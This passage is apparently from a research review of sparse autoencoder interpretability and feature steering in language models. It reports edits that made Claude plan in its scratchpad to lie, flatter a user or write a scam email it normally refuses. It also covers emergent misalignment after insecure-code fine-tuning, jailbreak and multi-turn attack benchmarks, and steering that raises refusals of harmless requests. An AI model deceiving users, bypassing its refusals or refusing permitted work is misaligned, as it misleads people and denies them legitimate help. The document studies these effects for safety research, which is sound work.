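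They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Splitting was also partly reversible. As the SAEs grew, the best feature for "starts with a" first got worse at detecting this and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features at once as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on active features may be causing much of the splitting.

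These results can be reconciled with Paulo and Belrose's. A large dictionary can contain most of a small one's features even if most of its own features rarely fire and change from run to run. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, too, the features that fired most often were the ones that appeared in every run. However, embedding models don't write text, so the persistence of their features is only indirect evidence about the models that people want to steer.

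### How much of the model the dictionary covers

One can also run a language model on the SAE's reconstruction alone, without adding the error back, and measure how much worse it predicts text. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered":

1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

The score is 1 − (L_SAE − L)/(L_zero − L), where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. Scores above 90% are common, but zeros damage the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If L is 2, L_SAE is 3 and L_zero is 13, the score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%, even though the model has become much worse.

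Bushnaq, who had warned that a small increase in loss can hide many missing features, preferred to measure the damage by how much training compute it would take to produce a model as bad as the one with the SAE inserted. Loss falls slowly as compute C grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, of which 1.5 is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the other 0.5 shrinks in proportion to C^−0.15. With a tenth of the compute, that second part would be 0.5 × 10^0.15 ≈ 0.71, for a total loss of 2.21. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.21 would score 98% on loss recovered, yet the model would perform only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

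The best result Bushnaq knew of came from OpenAI's 2024 SAE for GPT-4, which had 16 million features. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. He guessed that the figure for most SAEs would be between 1% and 10%, or lower. Studying how features in one layer produce features in another requires several SAEs at once, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

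People who replied broadly accepted the problem but disagreed about its importance. One pointed out that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find, and preferred to report the plain rise in loss. He or she guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway and thought researchers should judge them by their performance on practical tasks. Another wanted a second measure, of how well people can explain when each feature fires. Bushnaq noted that the model's own coordinates reconstruct its activations perfectly without explaining anything, so some such measure is necessary. He also suggested talking to the degraded model to find out how it is worse.

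Adding the error back avoids this damage, but editing features still can't change whatever the SAE missed, and SAEs are especially likely to miss rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features. Finding all of a model's features this way would take much more compute than training the model did.

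### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find readable features in untrained networks. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they fed the trained models random noise in place of each token's vector. A Llama model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature.

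The descriptions were nearly useless when the input was noise, but they often worked about as well for models with random weights as for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. A random network still passes on information about which token it has read, so an SAE can recover a feature for the token "cat" from it, and "the word cat" will be an excellent description of that feature.

Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, features responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

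The control doesn't always give this result. In earlier work on one-layer transformers, description scores separated trained models from random ones, and SAEs recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Still, a good description of a feature is not enough to show that the model learned the concept. Edits are better evidence. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated an apostrophe feature, predictions of the letter "s" changed, a link we wouldn't expect in a random network.

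### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons looked too tangled to read. In October and November 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, argued that neurons are mostly readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. He had helped find its best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a signal for cars seemed to be hidden among dog neurons for later neurons to read out. He now says that no later neuron reads out that combination. He also retrained the network with the same data and size but a better architecture, and the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

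Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities as neurons that started with one meaning and extended it. One neuron in a language model started out detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues examined the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. They estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on choices such as how many weak activations to count.

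*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with a simulation based on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.

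The 2.9% is open to the same objection as loss recovered. In the made-up model above, raising the loss by 2.9%, from 2 to 2.058, is equivalent to training with about half the compute. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description as vague as "western US states" would distinguish passages that activate a neuron for Colorado from passages about cooking. The simulation result is more impressive, though it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

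Another objection, from the pseudonymous LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that results on ordinary text may reveal little about unusual situations, where interpretability is largely meant to anticipate a model's behaviour. The user asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The same criticism applies to SAEs, because their features depend on the text used to train them.

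Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models are readable, so independent replications would be especially valuable. If the conclusion holds up, researchers could edit neurons directly, avoiding reconstruction error and dictionaries that change with the random seed. But a neuron with a clear function may not represent a complete concept. The model's representation of what the user wants might depend on hundreds of such neurons, and researchers would still have to find the right combination.

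### AlignSAE: choosing the concepts in advance

Another response to messy features is to train the SAE to represent chosen concepts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people and then froze it. They trained an SAE with 100,000 ordinary features and six reserved ones, one each for birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. After ordinary SAE training, they used labelled questions to train each reserved feature to respond to its own kind of fact.

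At layer 6, in the middle of the network, each reserved feature matched its intended relation, and together the features identified the relation in 91% of questions with unfamiliar phrasing. An ordinary SAE had spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the features could control the model's answers by asking about one fact while turning up the feature for another. When they asked for Grace Wendy Rivera's work city and turned up "university", GPT-2 answered "Florida International University", her correct university. At layer 6, such swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. At strength 2, about three quarters of the failures were still the right kind of answer, such as the wrong university. All the questions asked for a single fact, so the experiment didn't test reasoning that combines several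 facts.

AlignSAE makes edits easier because researchers know in advance which feature to change, but they can no longer claim that the method discovers the model's own concepts. The swaps show that GPT-2's answers depend on something close to the six directions, but they don't show that GPT-2 divides up biographies this way on its own. The same training might also have worked with "facts about places" and "facts about education". A concept that nobody labeled, such as "mistakes the raters won't notice", would still be somewhere among the 100,000 ordinary features, if the SAE captured it at all.

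### What follows for ontology

The evidence supports claims about individual features better than claims about whole dictionaries. It is reasonable to say that a model represents and uses a concept if similar features appear in SAEs trained with different seeds and ablating them changes the output as predicted. Researchers should also check cases where the concept is present but the feature does not activate, in case a narrower feature has absorbed it. With that much evidence, it matters little if another SAE's feature for the concept would have somewhat different boundaries.

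Paulo and Belrose describe the dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, but only one of many possible ways, so it is not reasonable to call it the model's ontology. This rules out one of the more ambitious hopes for SAEs, which was to list all of a model's features and then verify that the model would never lie. The list would have to be complete, and a feature missing from one SAE may turn up in another.

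Retargeting doesn't need a complete account of the model's concepts, but its target is likely to be a broad concept with many special cases, such as honesty or the user's intent. These broad concepts are the most prone to absorption. Editing an honesty feature might work on every example the researchers try and still miss a kind of dishonesty that has its own feature.

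## Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Mini: the first edits meant to change behaviour

In 2024, before most of the experiments on repeatability and absorption, researchers began editing SAE features to change how chat models behave. Anthropic worked with Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model at the time. A team from Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small open model. Both models are now far behind the best ones, but the experiments measured the side effects of feature edits as well as their intended effects, and the side effects were larger than the early demonstrations suggested.

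### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known edit used the Golden Gate Bridge feature from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Later that week, Anthropic gave the public 24 hours to talk to a version of Claude with the feature turned up. If a user asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love stories were about a car that longed to cross the bridge in the fog.

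*Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration, describes the edit as "a precise, surgical change" and contrasts it with prompting the model to play a bridge and with fine-tuning, which produces a new black box. The edit was precise in that it changed one known quantity, but its effects were much less precise, since most answers now mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant.

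Some less famous edits give better evidence that features do what their labels suggest. One feature fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on other programming errors, such as division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 3 times its maximum while Claude was reading correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on code with a bug, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

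Another feature fires on functions that add numbers. The researchers turned it up and asked what a function that multiplies its inputs would return for 1 and 2. Claude answered 3 and said the function returned their sum. If the feature had only made Claude talk about addition, the answer would probably still have been 2.

### Safety-related features and their discoverers' cautions

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features related to the ways a model might cause harm. Clamping them changed Claude's behaviour too:

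| Feature | Clamped to (multiple of maximum) | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a memory error into a short program |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user who claimed to have invented "stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
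| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| AI assistant | −2 | Described itself as a person |

Most of these edits made Claude worse, but in one experiment they made its answer more accurate. The researchers told Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which was impossible because the word was still in the conversation. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Clamping that feature to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget things. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

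This comes close to what Wentworth's proposal needs, a concept inside the model that makes it more truthful when turned up. But the experiment used a single prompt, and the researchers already knew Claude's claim was false. It doesn't show that either feature would make Claude admit to a falsehood nobody had noticed.

Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". A model trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots will have features for them, and representing lies is different from telling them. They thought it more important to learn when these features activate, for example during jailbreaks or when someone asks Claude about its goals.

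They also found that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation most changed Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". Over two example prompts, a feature's activity had a correlation of 0.12 with the effect of ablating it, compared with 0.81 for an estimate based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. A researcher who picks the most active feature will therefore often edit one that has little effect on the output.

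The researchers also ran a small comparison with steering vectors. They took seven features that had changed Claude's behaviour and built a steering vector for each concept from the one or two examples that had been enough to find the feature. Two of the vectors worked as well as the features, and the other five didn't work. This comparison favours SAEs because the researchers chose features they already knew worked. They noted that steering vectors might do as well or better with more examples. *AxBench* later made such comparisons systematically and included fine-tuning.

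### The social bias test

We can't tell from striking examples how often an edit works or what else it changes. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a more systematic test on the same model. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views, such as "gender bias awareness" and "multiple perspectives and balance". They varied the strength of each from −20 to 20 and measured the effects with multiple-choice questions.

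Two of the benchmarks tested ability, MMLU in general knowledge across many subjects and PubMedQA in medical research. For all 29 features, accuracy stayed fairly stable at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. If these strengths are in the same units as the earlier ones, the clamps that produced the bridge persona, the scam email and the racist abuse were all strong enough to damage Claude's general ability.

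The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of the decline. The prompt asked Claude to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without an edit, Claude offered completions with both "he" and "she". With the gender bias awareness feature at strength 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At strength 12, it ignored the nurse and rambled about the number of men who teach in elementary schools.

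The bias tests used feature strengths from −5 to 5. Their main benchmark, BBQ, consists of questions about people from different social groups, often without enough information to answer. It measures how much the model relies on stereotypes. Raising the "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. A neutrality feature reduced bias in all nine of the benchmark's categories.

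A model that answered at random would also look unbiased, since it would pick the stereotyped answer no more often than its opposite. Accuracy on the same questions is therefore an important check. Accuracy stayed about the same with the "multiple perspectives" feature but fell slightly with the neutrality feature, so the first result is more convincing.

Other edits had effects that were hard to predict from the feature's label. Raising the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%. The feature fires on discussions of gender bias, so turning it up may make gender more prominent in Claude's answers. The same edit increased age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age.

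The same thing happened with politics. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points.

Ordinary prompts had similar effects, so the SAE may not be the cause. Durmus gave Claude short descriptions of a political position and asked it to answer accordingly. Depending on the prompt about abortion, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. The abortion feature produced a narrower range of anti-immigration answers. Opinions on the two subjects often go together in the text Claude learned from, so a model that predicts text well may be right to link them, even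 though the link is a side effect for someone who wants to change only one opinion.

Anthropic described the results as mixed and concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its estimates were noisy because they came from ten sampled answers per question. It also did not compare feature steering with steering vectors, which have since done well on this task. *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, computed eight vectors for different kinds of bias from part of the BBQ data and tuned each one. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second bias benchmark and 1% on a third, and the vectors beat prompting in every case. They required labelled examples of bias, which are usually available for a known bias.

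### Making Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) had the more practical aim of making Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more reliably. Developers train chat models to refuse these requests, but users often get around the training with jailbreaks, and retraining the model after each new jailbreak is slow. O'Brien's team instead tried turning up a feature while the model ran.

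The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer. To find a refusal feature, they gave the model one plainly dangerous request and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped features from this set to an activity of 12 and counted refusals on a sample of 250 questions. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

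This procedure avoids a weakness of the bias test because it selects a feature by its effect on the output rather than by its label. It also needs very little data.

They compared the edit with two alternatives. One was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to consider safety before answering. The other was attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus more on that instruction. The first two columns of results below come from Wild Guard, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, many written in the style of jailbreaks. The third gives the success rate of an attack that leads the model towards harmful content over several turns. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

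| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 67.7% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

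The edit made the model refuse far more harmful requests, including kinds unrelated to the one used to find the feature, but it didn't make the model any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Without an edit, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 52 percentage points higher than for harmless ones. The gap was 50 points with the feature set to 10, and 28 with it set to 12. The feature seems to make the model more likely to refuse any request, which can be worthwhile when a mistake would do serious harm.

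Wild Guard's results overstate the problem for ordinary users, who rarely phrase harmless questions like jailbreaks. On XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless questions contain alarming words (such as how to "kill" a computer process), refusals rose from 21.6% to 36.4% with the feature at 10. The system prompt did worse, at 55.2%, but it had almost no effect on general ability and stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than the edit did at either strength.

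The fall in general ability was the more surprising drawback. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. The edited model got more questions wrong, including questions about mathematics. On MMLU, where each question has four options and guessing would score 25%, it chose answer C much more often than the others.

The damage to performance probably comes from this way of editing features in general, rather than from refusal being unusually entangled with everything else a model does. To check, the researchers turned up an unrelated feature that made Phi-3 Mini bring up Western philosophy. This could damage performance even more than turning up the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

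A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same problem as in Phi-3 Mini. On Wild Guard, refusals of harmful requests rose from 60% to 80% and refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 12%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. On XSTest, O'Brien and colleagues report that refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 60.65%, a much larger increase than in Phi-3 Mini, with no gain in refusals of harmful ones. They also give 60.65% as the edited model's GSM8K accuracy, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

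### Removing knowledge

Another approach to safety is unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model so that users can't get the model to reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, which found that editing SAE features could make a model unlearn biology knowledge.

An ordinary feature edit leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still there for anyone who can run the model without the edit. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, therefore used features to decide which weights to delete. They first fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models to memorise 1,500 invented private facts, such as a made-up person's Social Security number, with six phrasings of each question. Then they applied a method called FeatureErase:

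1. Find the features that are highly active when the model recalls the facts.
2. Use the SAE's weights to work out how much each of these features contributes to each neuron in an MLP layer.
3. Where the contribution exceeds a threshold, set the corresponding weights in that layer to zero.

Chen and colleagues compared FeatureErase with a method that finds neurons associated with the facts and deletes all their outgoing weights. The models failed to answer about 80% of the private questions after FeatureErase, compared with about 65% after neuron deletion. When the questions were rephrased, the models failed to answer about 70% after FeatureErase and about 25% after neuron deletion. They still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after FeatureErase, but only about 20% after neuron deletion.

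Features were clearly better guides than neurons here. One reason may be that ablating a single feature lowered the probability of a correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as ablating a single neuron. But the models still revealed about 30% of the secrets when someone rephrased the question, which would be unacceptable for real personal data. The test was also artificial, because the models had learned all the facts in one recent round of fine-tuning. Knowledge of biology comes from many sources and is useful for many other things, so removing it cleanly is probably harder.

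### Where the side effects come from

Mislabelled features explain some of the unexpected results in the bias test, but not the losses in Phi-3 Mini, where the researchers had chosen the feature for its effect.

Overlap between directions is a more general cause, and it affects features in later layers as well as those at the edited layer. If a small edit adds α times d_f, the activity of a later feature j changes by approximately

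Δu_j ≈ α (g_j · d_f)

where g_j is the direction in which a small push raises feature j fastest.

Stronger edits make this disproportionately worse because many features stay off until their input reaches a threshold. Suppose an edit's overlap with feature j is 0.05, and j switches on when its input rises by 0.3. An edit of strength 4 raises the input by 0.2 and leaves j off, while an edit of strength 8 raises it by 0.4 and switches j on. As strength increases, more unrelated features switch on. This may be why raising the strength from 10 to 12 in Phi-3 Mini increased refusals of harmful requests by about 5 percentage points but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points.

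A strong edit can also shrink the rest of the activation. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the original activation has length 10 and an edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size. An edit of length 50 shrinks it to 20%. This damage depends on the size of the edit and hardly at all on its meaning. It could help explain why a philosophy feature harmed Phi-3 Mini as much as a refusal feature did, and why one range of strengths was safe for all 29 features in Claude.

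The third cause is that the researchers applied their edits regardless of context. In the Claude experiments, they changed every token, including the user's question, so the model may have misread the question before it began to answer. The clamp also held the refusal feature at 10 or 12 while the model solved harmless mathematics problems, where refusal is useless. Anthropic suggested editing only the tokens of the answer, or changing a feature only when another is active. O'Brien and colleagues suggested turning up refusal only when a separate classifier finds a request suspicious. Later methods make the edit depend on the prompt.

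### Predicting side effects before an edit

Measuring side effects normally means making the edit and running many tests, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of features to choose from. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, published in June, Duan (2026) tested whether easily computed statistics can identify in advance the features with fewer side effects.

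Duan took 300 features from each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, he added its direction once, at the last token of many short passages from Wikipedia, and measured two things. The first was stability, or how similar the edit's effect on the next-token scores was from passage to passage. If Δ_i is the change in the scores for passage i and Δ̄ is the average change, stability is the average of

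cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)

which is 1 if the edit always pushes the scores in the same direction. The second was collateral spread, the number of later features whose activity changed noticeably, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the scores. Without that division, a feature could look clean just because it did very little.

The predictions came from a simple regression on properties of the unedited feature, such as how close its direction is to other features' directions, which features tend to be active with it, and how many next-token scores its direction affects directly. These properties predicted side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature fires. In GPT-2, the best predictor was crowding, meaning how many other features point in nearly the same direction, as the overlap explanation would suggest. In Pythia, the best predictor of collateral spread was the feature's direct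 effect on next-token scores.

Duan then used the predictions to choose features that were not used to fit the regression, and tested them on new text. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable and had less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy. The test confirmed only the stability advantage in Pythia and only the collateral spread advantage in Llama, and the advantage was weaker in Gemma. The regression therefore has to be refitted for each model, which requires first measuring the side effects of a few hundred features.

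These edits were also much milder than the ones that damaged Claude and Phi-3 Mini. Duan added each direction at strength 1 to a single token and counted disturbed features instead of wrong answers. A feature that disturbs few others in this test might still make a model much worse at arithmetic when clamped to 12 on every token. Screening also helps only if there are several features to choose from. O'Brien and colleagues identified at least five that increased refusal in Phi-3 Mini and used the most effective one. A feature that disturbs fewer others might need a higher strength to produce as many refusals, which would bring back some of the damage.

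## Removing a concept that the training data cannot separate

In the experiments on Claude and Phi-3 Mini, the researchers knew what behaviour they wanted and could have collected examples of it, so they could have fine-tuned the models instead. The case for editing is stronger when nobody can collect examples that would teach the right behaviour. This happens when a wanted rule and an unwanted rule give the same answer on all the available training data.

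### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. Only the first two of the four made-up biographies below could appear in that data.

| Biography | In the training data? | Answer by profession | Answer by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| He teaches chemistry at a university | Yes | Professor | Professor |
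| She works nights on a surgical ward | Yes | Nurse | Nurse |
| She holds a chair in history | No | Professor | Nurse |
| He looks after patients in intensive care | No | Nurse | Professor |

Training compares the classifier's answers with the labels, and both rules get the first two rows right. If f and g are the two rules, and f(x) = g(x) for every training example x with label y, then

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ ℓ(g(x), y)

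for any loss ℓ. A million more biographies of the same kind wouldn't break the tie. Training will still settle on something, but that depends on which rule the network picks up more easily, and the developer's intention has no influence on it.

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, gives a medical example in *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. If all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital. Fixing the data could mean moving sick patients between hospitals. The reporter in ARC's vault example is a harder case, because the footage that would separate the two concepts also fools the people who label it.

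Marks argues that interpretability should aim at cases like these, where standard training lacks either the data or the labels, and that standard training usually works better when a problem is easy to see in a model's outputs.

### SHIFT: ablating the features a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested the professor and nurse example. They ran real biographies of male professors and female nurses through the small model Pythia-70M, averaged the activations near the end of the network over all tokens, and trained a linear probe on these averages to predict the profession. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the probe's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender instead of profession.

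Their remedy, called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), starts by finding the SAE features that affect the classifier. The researchers had trained 19 SAEs on different parts of Pythia, with about 620,000 features in total. Ablating so many features one at a time would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If m is the classifier's loss and a is a feature's activity, then

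m(a set to 0) − m ≈ −a · s

where s is the average slope of m at ten points between a and zero. For a feature with activity 3 and an average slope of −0.2, the estimate is +0.6. Ablating the feature would raise the loss, so the classifier relies on it. The effects of 67 features exceeded the researchers' threshold.

They then inspected each of the 67 features, looking at the passages that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They marked one feature for removal because it fired on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", and kept another because it fired on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same ambiguous data with those features still ablated.

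The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, where random guessing would get gender right 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups (such as male nurses). The concept bottleneck method classifies biographies by their similarity to 20 keywords about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "faculty".

| Method | Uses balanced data? | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
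|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | No | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | No | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | No | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | Yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with gender labels | Yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | Yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

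With retraining, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of the classifier trained on balanced data and came within three points of it on the worst group, without using any labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses. Retraining didn't make the probe rely on gender again, because Pythia's weights stayed frozen and the ablations had removed most of the information about gender before it reached the probe.

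This is a success for SAEs, and the features were essential to it. Marks and colleagues tried to repeat the procedure with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Cammarata's recent audit suggests that neurons in larger models are much easier to interpret, so it would be worth trying the procedure with neurons again.

### Automating the judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replicated SHIFT on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. They scored each SAE by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

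(A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

where each A is a profession accuracy. In the experiment above, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Claude's judgements agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, and it tended to miss features that were related to a concept. On the other hand, a single good SAE was enough, whereas the original experiment had used SAEs all over the model.

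*SAEBench* (2025) turned this into a standard test for new SAEs. It picks features using a probe trained on labels for the unwanted concept, which is fast but no longer tests whether anyone could have found that concept without labels. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) has the same limitation. Its SAEs, specialised for rare concepts, raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5%, but with features chosen on the balanced set.

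The models have also stayed small. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, still runs the benchmark on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In reply to this kind of complaint, Marks argues in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that solving even a toy problem that nobody else can solve is evidence that an insight is real. That seems right about the features, but it doesn't show that the procedure scales. A person can inspect 67 features in an afternoon, but a frontier model's decision might depend on thousands, many of them much harder to name than "female pronouns".

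### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier attached to a frozen model. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to fine-tuning in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their method, CAFT, needs a set of directions that a person has recognised as unwanted. During fine-tuning, it removes those directions from the activations. For one direction d of length 1, the activation h becomes

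h′ = h − (h · d)d

Unlike the feature ablation in SHIFT, this edit removes the whole component of h along d, whatever activation the SAE's encoder assigns to the feature. If h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the rest of the model receives (0, 4).

During training, the projection prevents later layers from using the concept to fit the data, because it removes the concept from the activations they receive from that point. It also removes the component along d from the gradient passing back to earlier layers, so training doesn't push those layers to add more of the concept there. After training, researchers switch the projection off. Later layers then receive the concept again, but the new task hasn't taught the model to rely on it.

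Casademunt and colleagues first tested CAFT on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. They then used it against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, in this case writing insecure code, also starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. The training examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "be malicious in general", and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the first.

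One version of CAFT takes its directions from an SAE. The other takes them from principal component analysis (PCA). Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, give these results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters:

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on new coding prompts |
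|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on 39.9% of the prompts, so both versions kept more than four fifths of the increase that ordinary fine-tuning produced. The PCA version cut misaligned answers by seven eighths, while the SAE version cut them by only 40%. The experiment therefore supports removing a concept during training more strongly than it supports using SAEs to find the concept.

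The 4.0% figure excludes incoherent answers. Under an older scoring method that includes them, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report a misalignment rate of 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but they give no figure for CAFT.

An independent test of CAFT gave weaker results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used CAFT on three models with one to two billion parameters while training them on documents about invented facts. The unwanted effect was a constant shift in the activations that revealed the training topic. CAFT reduced this shift modestly, leaving much of it in all three models. However, the ablated directions were average differences in activations that nobody had identified as a recognisable concept.

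### Whether training finds another route

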